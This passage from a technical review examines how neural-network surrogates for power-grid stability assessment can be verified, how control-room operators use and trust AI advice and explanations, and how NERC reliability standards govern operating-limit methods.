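- z ≤ ẑ_max·r
- z ≤ ẑ − ẑ_min·(1 − r)

where ẑ_min and ẑ_max are bounds on the sum. If r = 0, the constraints force z to be 0. If r = 1, they force z to equal ẑ. The rest of the network is linear, so the whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can solve exactly.

An invented network with a single unit shows what this can prove. It predicts how far the frequency would fall, in Hz, if the largest generator tripped while producing P gigawatts:

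predicted drop = 0.5 + 1.5·max(0, P − 0.9)

The output P lies between 0.6 and 1.2 GW, and the grid tolerates a frequency drop of 0.8 Hz. The solver finds that the predicted drop first reaches 0.8 Hz at P = 1.10 GW. This proves that the network gives a "secure" verdict for every output from 0.6 up to 1.10 GW, including untested values. But according to the nadir formula, with 120 GW·s of stored energy and the usual reserve, the true limit is about 1.07 GW. The verdict is therefore wrong between 1.07 and 1.10 GW, even though the proof is valid.

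If engineers can also write the correct answer as an equation, the solver can search for the network's worst error. Here the network underestimates the drop by at most 0.0625 Hz, at P = 0.9. Operators can use this bound without understanding the network. If they raise the alarm at a predicted drop of 0.73 Hz instead of 0.8 Hz, they will never miss a breach, as long as the nadir formula is right, but they will get a few false alarms between 1.05 and 1.07 GW.

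### From 9 buses to 793

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis introduced this method to power systems in 2019, in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. Their network, which had 150 ReLU units, classified a state of a 9-bus grid as safe if the grid could lose any one line without overloads. Starting with every input at its minimum, they calculated how far the inputs could rise before the classification could change. One version of the network provably classified all states up to 32.7% of the input range as safe. Dense sampling put the true limit at 31.7%, so the proved region included some unsafe states, as in the invented example.

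The calculation quickly became harder as the neural network grew. For a 400-unit network on a 162-bus grid, the solver had found no solution after 50 minutes. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis then set 80% of the weights to zero and retrained the network. Its accuracy stayed above 99%, and the same calculation took 22 to 30 seconds.

They also tested a network that classified states of a 14-bus grid by small-signal stability as well as the usual limits. For more than 99% of the test states, changing the inputs by up to 1% of their range could not change the classification. For the rest, they still had to recalculate the state's security by conventional methods, because a small change can move a state across the real stability boundary, in which case the new classification is correct. On the 9-bus grid, adding 1,152 misclassified states found this way to the training data raised the accuracy from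 97.8% to 99.5%.

Where possible, newer verifiers bound the network's outputs instead of solving the full program. They enclose each ReLU unit between straight lines, carry the bounds through the network layer by layer, and split a unit into its on and off cases only if the bounds are too loose. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) adapted one of these tools to generator and line limits, with speed-ups that could exceed a factor of 100. Earlier checks against the full AC equations had taken up to five hours on small grids.

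Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, went further by making the verifier part of the training. Their networks predict the voltages that result from the cheapest dispatch, and training penalises the worst violation that the verifier cannot rule out. The table shows how far a voltage could stray outside its limits, where 1.0 is the nominal voltage:

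| Grid | Hidden units | Ordinary training: worst in tests | Ordinary training: proved bound | With verifier: worst in tests | With verifier: proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 300 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 300 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 450 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 750 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the proved bound. A bound of 53 times the nominal voltage mostly reflects how loose the calculation is. The improved bound of 0.35 is much more informative, but it still cannot rule out a voltage outside its limits by 35% of nominal, and Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that it may need to shrink further before widespread use. On the largest grid, the new training also raised the worst violation seen in 5,000 tests from 0.01 to 0.05. A company would have to choose between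 the better test result and the better guarantee.

### Why stability is harder to verify

Engineers can write voltage limits into the verifier because they are algebraic conditions. Whether a grid survives a fault depends on differential equations that the verifier cannot easily include. Proofs about a stability surrogate therefore tend to show that its prediction stays the same throughout a region, and engineers need other evidence that the prediction is correct.

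Another approach is to train a network to produce a stability certificate, a function that proves the grid is stable if it has certain mathematical properties. Those properties then have to be checked. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses formal verification only for small grids, because the computing burden grows with size, and checks larger ones empirically. It extrapolates, perhaps reasonably, that success on enough small and medium grids makes a rigorous guarantee for medium grids "almost assured".

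*Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) describes a purely empirical check. The procedure samples grid states, adds any counterexamples and nearby states to the training data, and retrains until a validation set contains no counterexamples, then repeats the check on a larger test set. If 10,000 random states yield no counterexample, the failure rate could still be about 0.03%, and an optimiser that uses the certificate as a constraint may find those failures.

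### Physics-informed training

Physics-informed training adds the grid's equations to the error that training minimises. For a generator whose state x obeys dx/dt = f(x), the network's prediction x̂ should minimise

average of (dx̂/dt − f(x̂))² + average of (x̂ − x)² + average of (x̂(0) − x(0))²

The first term, the residual, measures how badly the prediction violates the equation. It requires no simulation results, so developers can calculate it at as many points as they like. The second term compares the prediction with simulated states, and the third compares the starting points.

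A small residual does not ensure a small error in the predicted state. In the nadir example, the frequency initially falls by 0.25 Hz per second, and the fall slows to zero over eight seconds. Suppose a network underestimates the rate of fall by 0.03 Hz per second throughout. The error accumulates, and the network predicts a nadir of 49.23 Hz instead of 49.0 Hz. Since the limit is 49.2 Hz, this small residual causes a missed alarm.

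*Verification and Validation of Physics-Informed Surrogate Component Models for Dynamic Power-System Simulation* (Ellinas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a network that imitates a detailed generator model. The residual appeared in short bursts, while the error in the predicted state built up over time. Mathematicians have begun to connect the residual to the error. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) derives error bounds from the residual for Lyapunov equations, whose solutions can serve as stability certificates. *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) calculates rigorous, computer-checkable upper and lower bounds on the true solutions of ordinary differential equations.

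The framework in *Physics-informed machine learning for power system dynamics* (2025) combines this kind of training with efforts to make the network transparent and verify that it is correct. For transparency, it uses Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. An engineer can plot these curves, although a large network has too many to take in at once. The framework also includes the simulator that *PINNSim* (2023) presented as a proof of concept. The simulator uses a separate network for each component and calculates how the components interact, so no network has to learn the whole grid.

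This design keeps the network equations explicit, but a component model that is accurate in isolation may not be accurate enough inside a simulator. When Ellinas and colleagues introduced the same small error into a generator's current in a strong grid and a weak one, the resulting deviation was 2.3 times as large in the weak grid. They also searched for the largest errors in their learned generator models and found larger ones than random sampling did, mostly near the edges of the operating region. They consider such models promising for restricted regions but not yet suitable as unrestricted replacements.

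### Screening with simulation as a fallback

A control room can use a surrogate to decide which cases to simulate, instead of proving that the surrogate is right. The surrogate clears the easy cases, and the control room simulates the rest. The difficulty is choosing cases so that simulation catches most of the alarms the surrogate misses.

Cremer and Strbac (2019), in *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, rank the cases by the risk of relying on the surrogate. Their method has four steps:

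1. Train a classifier for each contingency and calibrate its scores, so that about 90% of the states with a score of 0.9 are in fact secure.
2. Choose the verdict with the lower expected cost, given the probability of the contingency and the costs of both kinds of error.
3. Multiply the remaining expected cost by the probability of the operating state.
4. Simulate the cases with the highest results first, until the time runs out.

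Including the probability of the contingency greatly changes the verdicts. Suppose a missed alarm costs 10,000 times as much as a false one, and the contingency has a probability of 0.0002. Under their formula, the model raises an alarm when the chance of insecurity exceeds about 33%. If the contingency is ten times as likely, the threshold drops to about 5%.

On a 6-bus test grid with two contingencies, the surrogates misclassified a small share of 3,000 cases, and the ranking placed all of these errors among the first 104 cases. Cremer and Strbac conclude that the number of conventional assessments can fall by up to 95% at the same risk tolerance. For one contingency, they also tried simulating only the cases classified as "secure". Finding every missed alarm this way took simulations of 1,205 of the 1,500 cases, while simulating cases in ranked order found every error of either kind within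 59.

The results on data from the French grid were weaker. The surrogates were wrong in 1,093 of 16,500 cases, and the first 2,215 assessments found only half of these errors. At 57 seconds per simulation, 2,215 simulations would take 35 hours if run one after another. The ranking reduced risk faster, halving it after 1,167 assessments, because it puts the most serious potential errors first. Both studies used a static criterion, such as whether lines would be overloaded, so they do not establish the same saving for voltage collapse or loss of synchronism.

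Cremer and Strbac could tell that 104 assessments were enough because they knew the correct answer for every test case. An operator would not know when the last error had been found, and the method offers no theoretical guarantee on the remaining risk. The ranking also requires estimates of how likely each contingency is. When these probability estimates or the cost estimates were wrong by a factor of ten for all contingencies, the risk rose significantly, although the method still outperformed a standard classifier.

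Ranking cases for simulation by the surrogate's uncertainty works only if the surrogate assigns high uncertainty to the cases it gets wrong. Calibration achieves this for states similar to the calibration data. For a network configuration missing from that data, the surrogate can make a wrong prediction with low uncertainty, and the case then ranks too low to be simulated.

### Models that abstain

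When a case is too unfamiliar, a model that abstains gives no answer and sends the case to simulation. Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026), in *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, built one around an archive of past simulations. For a new grid state, the program looks for earlier states with the same lines on and off, then averages their critical clearing times, giving more weight to the most similar states. If it finds no match, it gives no estimate.

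They tested it on a standard 39-bus grid and on seven months of data from ELES, the Slovenian transmission operator. The line configuration never changed on the test grid, and the program could answer for 99.9996% of the records, each of which combines a state with a contingency. On the Slovenian data, coverage depended on which past cases the program could use:

| Archive available to the program | Coverage |
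|---|---|
| All other states, including later ones | 73.47% of records |
| Only earlier states | 56.34% of records |
| Frozen at a cutoff date | At most 2.84% of later states have a match |

Restricting the archive to earlier states raised the average error by only 10%, from 0.048 to 0.053 seconds on the records that remained covered. Cerar and colleagues therefore conclude that the archive's coverage is the main constraint and matters more than accuracy. Of the 1,785 line configurations in the data, 1,049 occurred in only one hourly snapshot. The others usually lasted a few hours and rarely recurred. If a company stopped adding to such an archive, its program would soon almost never return an answer.

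Abstention also adds simulation work. Cerar and colleagues had the program refer a state to simulation if any contingency lacked an estimate or had an estimated clearing time below 0.2 seconds. With later states available, it referred 81% of the Slovenian states. Many referrals were unavoidable because 62% of the states actually fell below that threshold. The study chose the threshold, so this does not mean that the Slovenian grid was insecure. The program cleared about 820 states without simulation, but roughly 68 of those, or about one in twelve, should have been referred, even though the program abstained on unfamiliar configurations.

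The matching rule may be stricter than the physics requires. Every line whose status varied in the data belonged to a neighbouring country's grid, and some of those lines probably had little effect on Slovenian generators. When Cerar and colleagues dropped the rule in three samples of 300 states, the average error fell, but the largest error rose by 4.5% to 22%. A more flexible rule would need a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a state is. Distance to the nearest past case was the best indicator of error on the Slovenian data, but it was worse than choosing at random on the 39-bus grid.

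### The limits of a guarantee

A proof holds only under the conditions it assumes. Giraud and colleagues verified their neural networks for loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, so the guarantee does not cover a holiday night with demand at 55%. Their proofs also assume a fixed grid configuration. When a line goes out for maintenance, the equations change, so engineers need a new proof and perhaps a new surrogate. The Slovenian data give a sense of how often that could happen if every configuration change required a new proof.

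Within the region, a proof that compares a surrogate with a simulator does not cover behaviour that the simulator leaves out, such as the disconnection of small generators in Britain in August 2019. Statistical guarantees have a similar weakness. Ellinas and colleagues use conformal calibration, which measures a surrogate's errors on known cases and sets an interval wide enough to contain, say, 95% of future values. The method assumes that future cases resemble the known ones, and the standard version gave intervals that were too narrow when known cases were few.

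Simulation is an imperfect fallback. In the Slovenian project, attempts to assess 707 of 5,136 operating states ended in errors, some because the network configuration was unexpected. A surrogate that abstains on unusual configurations may therefore refer them to a simulator that also fails on them. The simulations also stopped four seconds after the start of the fault, so they could classify a grid as stable even if its generators lost step later.

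These objections are not a reason to prefer an explanation of the model. If a surrogate was trained on a simulator that was wrong, even a faithful attribution would not reveal the error. For a single "secure" verdict, a tight error bound or a successful simulation protects better than a list of influential inputs, although it may not satisfy those who hold that accountable people must be able to give reasons.

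### What an explanation still adds

An explanation of the grid helps engineers decide what to prove about a surrogate. For example, they need to understand the role of inertia to know that more stored energy should never deepen the nadir. A solver can check whether the surrogate follows this rule by running two copies of it on inputs that differ only in stored energy and searching for a case in which the copy given more energy predicts the lower nadir. If the solver finds none, the surrogate follows the rule throughout the region searched.

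An explanation of a model can also show that a proof about it doesn't address the relevant problem. The surrogate that used solar output as a proxy for stored energy could pass a test showing that small changes to its inputs never change its classification. Its list of inputs reveals the problem because stored energy is missing from it. The two-copy test is impossible for the same reason.

When a check fails, the counterexample shows where the surrogate is wrong but not why. Suppose the solver finds a state in which the surrogate overestimates the nadir by 0.3 Hz. Retraining on that state may correct the error there but not in other states. If an attribution shows that the surrogate relied on a faulty measurement, engineers can correct the measurement in every case.

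Cerar and colleagues' program shows that one archive of past cases can provide both a check and an explanation. Each estimate comes with the past cases that produced it, so an engineer can check whether they resemble the present state. The program abstains when the archive has no earlier case with the same lines in service, so the reason for abstaining is also clear. Cerar and colleagues did not test whether operators benefit from either feature. On the covered Slovenian data, the program was about as accurate as a boosted-tree model, but on the 39-bus grid the best tree-based model had about a quarter of its error, so a company that wanted the supporting cases there would have to accept a less accurate estimate.

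## What control-room operators need from an explanation

An operator who receives an alarm from a surrogate model has only minutes to respond and is usually handling other problems at the same time.

### The operator's task

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists nine kinds of task that can endanger the grid if operators neglect them or do them badly. Operators balance generation against demand, control voltage, maintain reserves and respond when a flow or voltage passes its operating limit. In an emergency they can also order load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to save the rest of the grid.

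Operators often face several of these tasks at once, each with its own deadline, and some have to wait until others are finished. A major disturbance can also set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. If 1,000 alarms arrived within ten minutes, an operator would have 0.6 seconds to read each one. Reading just 20 explanations at half a minute each would take the full ten minutes and leave no time to act on them.

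Operators rely on experience and written procedures, but some of the most serious events are so rare that an operator may never face one. Kamyab, Henneaux and Labeau (2024) note that timely manual action can halt a cascade of outages during its slow phase, but that operators under stress may not carry it out perfectly. Quiet periods may also be getting shorter. Using interviews and questionnaires, Svensson found that the more volatile grid has shifted control-room work from monitoring to action.

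Cassiadoro and colleagues give six conditions that a new tool must meet before control-room staff will accept it. It must address a real problem, be accurate, resolve the problem unambiguously, present a clear message, be available around the clock and let the operator take manual control if it fails. The list does not include an explanation of how the tool works, but they do say that tools that calculate risk should show which factors they use and how they combine them. The list is based on the researchers' decades of control-room experience, not on an experiment.

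For the alarm in the nadir example, a display that meets these conditions could be short:

- If the 1.2 GW unit trips, the frequency will fall to 49.0 Hz. The limit is 49.2 Hz.
- An hour ago it would have fallen to 49.4 Hz. Since then, stored energy has dropped from 200 to 120 GW·s.
- Moving 201 MW from unit A to unit B restores the limit. The simulator has confirmed this for all listed contingencies.

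Each line describes the grid rather than the surrogate. The operator can compare the stored energy with the value on another screen and look up the redispatch in the procedures.

### Mental models and automation bias

A mental model is a person's working idea of how something behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) argues that operators need mental models of the grid, of the AI system's capabilities and limits, of their own strengths and weaknesses, and of how their decisions interact with their colleagues' decisions.

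The short display above updates the operator's mental model of the grid, while explanations of the surrogate help the operator form a mental model of the AI system. For example, an operator who knows that the surrogate uses solar output as a stand-in for stored energy will doubt its alarms after a synchronous condenser starts up. This use of solar output applies to every prediction the surrogate makes, so the operator can learn about it in training. Printing it beside each alarm would have little benefit and would distract from information that has changed since the last alarm.

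Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice without checking it enough. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a danger because the system raised no alarm. With a stability surrogate, the second error is more serious because the operator then misses the same danger the model missed. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice.

One way to counter both errors is to give operators several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. GridOptions, a tool used in the control room of the Dutch-German grid company TenneT, offers several remedies for overloaded lines and shows evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because operators have to apply their own expertise to choose. Comparing options takes longer than accepting a recommendation. GridOptions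 works up to 24 hours ahead, so its users have time to do this, but an operator who has ten minutes to prevent a voltage collapse may not.

### What ERCOT and CIGRE ask for

Tirupati and Fu (2025) write in *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* that the Texas grid operator ERCOT requires its applications to be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable. Their reasons include keeping the power on, regulatory compliance, legal disputes and data retention. Only the first concerns control-room operators. The others concern people who examine a decision afterwards, and saved records may be more useful to them than an explanation.

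Tirupati and Fu also adopt four principles from NIST, the US standards institute:

1. The system gives an explanation.
2. Its audience can understand the explanation.
3. The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its decision.
4. The system recognises when it lacks the confidence or data to give a reliable result.

The third principle is faithfulness. It can conflict with the second, that operators should be able to understand the explanation, because a faithful account of a large neural network may be far too long for an operator to understand in the time available. A model follows the fourth principle if it abstains on unfamiliar grid states, as the Slovenian archive program does.

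The two engineers illustrate the principles with forecasts of large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can cut their demand when prices rise. An explanation of such a forecast might name the temperature, the time of day and the electricity price. The AI tools they listed as in operation in February 2025 made such forecasts, predicted how full batteries would be, and detected cybersecurity threats, but none assessed stability. Experience with forecasts may not transfer well to stability assessment, because operators learn within hours whether a forecast was right, but learn that a "secure" verdict was wrong only if the contingency happens or someone simulates it.

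ERCOT's August 2025 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, presents explanation mainly as a way to overcome distrust. It notes that power-system experts hesitate to trust recommendations from models they cannot follow, especially where reliability is crucial. It proposes running an explainable model alongside the original to make the results accurate, understandable and trustworthy. The second model may make the results easier to understand, but it cannot make them more accurate, and Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations also applies to it.

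The international engineering association CIGRE was more concerned about excessive trust. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* summarises the findings of a working group that finished in mid-2024. The group surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, about where they used or planned to use machine learning and what stood in the way. Dynamic security assessment was one of five applications the group then chose for closer study, based on their maturity and the industry's interest. The group cites a warning about over-reliance in financial markets, where machine learning is already widespread, and adds that with less human oversight, people can end up understanding less about how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

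An explanation that only makes operators more willing to follow the model would ease ERCOT's problem but worsen CIGRE's. To help with both, an explanation has to raise operators' trust when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong.

A later CIGRE paper, *Towards trustworthy artificial intelligence in grid control* (2026), proposes introducing such a system in three stages: specifying requirements, developing it offline and running it online under supervision. The paper sets separate criteria for moving from each stage to the next. Its case study is about protection settings, but a supervised period would also let control-room staff see a stability surrogate's errors before they depend on it.

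### Trials with grid operators

Few researchers have tested AI advice on people who run grids, and the trials are small. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the recommender ACAT in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. When the loss of a grid element would cause a violation, ACAT proposes a sequence of actions to prevent the violation. The only participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience of control-room operation. He solved each scenario once with ACAT and once without, on different days, in trials of about ten minutes.

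He was slightly faster without ACAT, though the difference was not statistically significant, and he took about as many actions either way. He often ignored the recommendations and relied on the operations manual and his own knowledge instead. His average ratings for the components of trust in ACAT ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 on a five-point scale. His heart rate suggested a slightly higher mental load early in the trials with ACAT, perhaps because he was scrutinising advice he did not trust.

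Some reasons for his distrust were mundane. ACAT identified places on the grid by bus number, but operators know substations by name, so he would have had to translate each recommendation before using it. Its proposals also departed from common operating practice. A list of the inputs that influenced the neural network would not have solved either problem.

Later experiments at the same laboratory involved operations engineering staff and a 118-bus test grid. Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, scored each solution partly by the cost and risk of the control actions. Participants with the recommender matched or beat the score of the participant without it in 57% of scenarios, and beat the recommender working alone in 83%. The engineers thus improved on the tool's advice more reliably than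 the tool improved on the engineers' own decisions. The study covered both transient stability and steady-state problems, but its score did not measure whether participants recognised bad advice.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions at TenneT with the tool's entire user group of eight senior operators. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, four operators needed no help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust averaged 69. The operators differed on how much transparency they needed and were neutral about relying on AI.

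Three of the eight also used the tool freely while the researchers recorded what they did, which the researchers describe in 20 steps. The operators found the overloaded hours and lines, compared strategies, and checked the line loadings under the chosen strategy. They then opened a drawing of the substation to see which switches to operate, unless they already knew. They judged each proposal by its predicted effect on the grid, and none of the steps involved finding out how the algorithm had produced the strategies.

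The three rated their workload at practically zero, but two of them were among the best performers, and nothing went wrong during the sessions. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no cases of poor AI advice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues add that GridOptions still needs measures of uncertainty and reliability before operators can trust it adequately.

Other kinds of control room offer some indirect evidence. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of participants followed procedures on a screen, and the other had the same screen plus a box that showed the root cause of a predicted failure, even before the alarm, and summarised what to do. The box resembles what a grid operator needs, but it combines an explanation with a recommendation, so any difference between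 the groups could come from either.

The grid trials have the same limitation, because they compare advice with no advice or study a single version of a tool. None of them gave operators the same advice with and without an explanation, so they don't show whether explanations improve operators' decisions. To settle this, a trial would also have to include wrong advice. With a user group as small as TenneT's, it would need many cases per person. If eight operators each judged ten wrong recommendations, half of them with explanations, the researchers could compare 40 decisions made with explanations and 40 made without.

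### A budget for attention

An AI system can also tell operators when to distrust it without explaining why. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition based on this idea. Entrants wrote programs to keep part of a simulated 118-bus grid running while lines failed or went out for maintenance. When a program had low confidence in its own actions, it could warn a simulated operator and say which of three areas the trouble was in.

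Warnings used up an attention budget α, which had a maximum of 3. At each five-minute step,

- α falls by 1 if the program raises an alarm
- α rises by 1.5/288 otherwise, or 1.5 per day

A program could therefore raise at most three alarms in quick succession, and it had to wait 16 hours to regain each one. Relevant alarms counted for 30% of the final score and the cost of operating the grid for 70%.

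A control room's budget of 1.5 false alarms a day is hard to meet. Suppose a stability surrogate checks 1,980 contingencies every ten minutes and raises false alarms in only 0.1% of cases. That makes about two false alarms per cycle, or 285 a day. Many would be repeats, but the operator would still see far too many. Simulating the flagged cases would take about two minutes per cycle, at a minute each, and would remove the false alarms before anybody had to read an explanation of them.

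The competition modelled the operator with a formula, so its results cannot show how people respond to such warnings. A real operator's attention does not recover at a constant rate, and a warning is less disruptive on a quiet night than during a storm. Much like Krishnan, Marot and colleagues accept that a trustworthy model need not be explainable, but they consider it important that operators know when to take over from an imperfect one.

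### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a surrogate's output into ordinary prose. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) has developed one for grid operation, called eGridGPT. NREL's *Co-Simulation Meets AI* describes it as a control-room tool that would run on a company's own computers and give operators guidance and decision support. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, warn of hallucination, meaning fluent but false output, and call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight.

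How well a language model can explain a surrogate's stability prediction depends on the information it receives. Suppose it receives the grid measurements and the surrogate's predicted frequency nadir of 49.0 Hz, and writes that the nadir is low because little stored energy remains. That may be true of the grid but false of the surrogate, which may have no measure of stored energy. If another surrogate calculated 49.0 Hz differently, the language model would receive the same input, so its text could not reflect the difference. A more capable language model would not solve this problem, because its input would still lack information about how the surrogate reached its prediction.

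If the language model also receives SHAP values, its text can be no more faithful than those values. It may still omit the baseline or present an input's contribution to the prediction as a physical cause. Developers can test whether the text depends on the SHAP values by shuffling them among the inputs. If the text still gives low stored energy as the reason, it is based on textbook knowledge rather than the SHAP values.

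A third arrangement has the language model run conventional grid software and report the results. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review, describes two such systems, X-GridAgent and GridMind, which run power-flow and contingency studies from plain-language requests. The review argues that operators need to see the assumptions and the computational path behind a recommendation. It credits DrAgent, a fault-analysis system, with providing step-by-step reasoning that operators can inspect. However, written reasoning may differ from what determined the answer. A log of the program run, its inputs and its result is better evidence because an engineer can repeat the calculation.

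Even accurate systems can make mistakes when they copy results into prose. If an account has 20 figures and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of accounts will contain at least one error. A fixed template avoids this risk because ordinary software can fill in the nadir, the limit and the change since the last hour. Language models have a clearer advantage when operators ask questions that templates don't cover.

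Such questions are common in training and planning studies, where there is also more time to check the answers. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, propose language-model agents that let trainees explore grid behaviour without first mastering every simulation tool. They note that expert operators have little time to mentor newcomers. Trainees may benefit most from such help, but they are the least likely to notice a wrong explanation because they are still learning how the grid behaves.

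### Whether trust shows that an explanation is adequate

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking users how much they trust the system. The European project AI4REALNET, for instance, has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. Its protocols for human users assess workload, trust and user experience, according to the EU research portal CORDIS. These measures are useful because operators will not use a tool they distrust, but users can report high trust in a system even when its explanations are bad.

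An invented example shows why. A tool gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 90. Operators who reject its advice decide for themselves and get 80% of cases right. The table compares three versions of the tool:

| Explanation | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct decisions | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 87.0 | 7.0 |
| Persuasive in every case | 95% | 95% | 89.5 | 9.5 |
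| Exposes most errors | 80% | 20% | 92.8 | 2.0 |

The persuasive explanation produces the most trust. It also increases the number of correct decisions, because the tool is right more often than the operators. But operators follow wrong advice more often than they would with no explanation, and if some of that advice consists of missed alarms, the extra 2.5 errors could easily outweigh the gain. The third version leads to the most correct decisions and the least wrong advice followed, although operators follow its advice in only 74 of the 100 cases.

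A trial with only correct advice, like the one at TenneT, would rank the versions differently. Operators would decide correctly in 94% of cases with no explanation, 99% with the persuasive explanation and 96% with the one that exposes errors. The researchers would then recommend the version that most encourages automation bias. To avoid this, they need to report separately how often operators follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

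Low trust is equally hard to interpret. The engineer who tested ACAT rated it poorly, but it was an early prototype whose proposals did not match operating practice, so his caution may have been justified. A more persuasive explanation might have raised the ratings without improving the recommendations. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that greater transparency may not be enough to build trust, and that developers should also consider improving the tool's performance.

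## What North American reliability standards require

Grid companies in the United States must follow reliability standards. The standards that govern operating limits require a documented method, stated stability criteria, a list of contingencies and records that an auditor can check. None of them requires a company to explain how a model reached its answer.

### How a standard becomes mandatory

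The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit body that writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Its authority in the United States comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act, under which the federal regulator FERC certified it in 2006. In April 2024, according to *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, over 1,800 registered organisations had to keep evidence of their compliance with over 100 standards.

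MOD-033-3, a standard on checking grid models, took 21 months to go from the first request for public comment to approval by FERC. According to the timetable in the second draft of NERC's *Steady-State and Dynamic System Model Validation* (2025), a NERC committee released that request in May 2024. A drafting team then wrote the text, and the industry commented and voted on it in April and May 2025. A second round followed in August and September, with a final ballot and adoption by NERC's board planned for the autumn. NERC filed the standard with FERC on 4 November, and FERC approved it in February 2026 in its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026).

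The participants belong to ten industry segments, including market operators, generators, large and small electricity users and government bodies (NERC, *Consideration of Comments*, 2015). Their objections can change a standard considerably. When NERC rewrote its rules on operating limits, many companies argued that a standard on methodology should not determine when an operator had exceeded a limit. The drafting team revised that requirement and added new ones to the control-room standards (NERC, *Consideration of Comments*, 2021).

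FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a subject, but it does not write the text. Once a standard is in force, six regional organisations help NERC monitor compliance by reviewing companies' evidence, either in full or by sampling. Each requirement has a risk rating, and violations have severity levels set out in a table. Both affect the penalty, which under federal law can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

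The process can move faster when FERC presses for a standard. In July 2026, FERC directed NERC to file standards for data centres and other computational loads, as Patel reported in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). The draft had passed its final ballot by mid-October. It covers loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026), and it will not be binding until FERC approves it. These standards treat AI as a source of demand and do not cover its use in assessing the grid.

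### The operating-limit methodology

NERC formally calls an operating limit a System Operating Limit. ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023) gives the definition in force since April 2024, which covers equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits.

NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, or FAC-011-4, took effect on the same date. It applies to reliability coordinators, the organisations that oversee the grid across a wide area. There were 12 of them on NERC's US register in December 2025. Each must have "a documented methodology" for setting limits. For stability limits, the methodology must

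- specify criteria, including any margins, for at least steady-state voltage stability, transient voltage response, angular stability and the damping of oscillations
- name the contingencies, which must include the loss of any one generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device (such as a capacitor bank) or pole of a DC link
- describe how limits are determined, considering transfers, load, generation and equipment out of service
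- describe how detailed the study models must be
- rule out any reliance on the automatic schemes that disconnect customers when frequency or voltage falls too low.

The four minimum criteria do not include frequency stability, because NERC deals with frequency mainly in separate standards on balancing. The criteria would therefore apply to a surrogate model that predicts the frequency nadir only if the coordinator added one for frequency.

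A footnote leaves the choice of technique open, permitting "real-time stability assessments, predetermined stability limits or other offline analysis techniques". A neural network trained on simulations could plausibly qualify, since NERC neither mentions nor excludes machine learning. Australia, by contrast, requires companies to submit each limit as an equation.

The severity table grades violations by how complete the documented methodology is, so an auditor would look for missing content. A coordinator with no documented methodology commits a severe violation. If the methodology omits only one part of the requirement on stability limits, the violation is of the lowest severity, even if the missing part is the stability criteria. The table has no entry for a methodology that produces inaccurate limits.

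NERC's *Establish and Communicate System Operating Limits*, or FAC-014-3, puts the methodology to use. Transmission operators, usually utilities, must set the limits for their own parts of the grid in accordance with their coordinator's methodology. The coordinator itself sets a stability limit if the instability would affect more than one operator or a neighbouring coordinator's area. At least once a year, it must give the affected planners the following information about each stability limit:

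- its value
- the facilities "critical to the derivation" of the limit
- the critical contingency
- the associated system conditions
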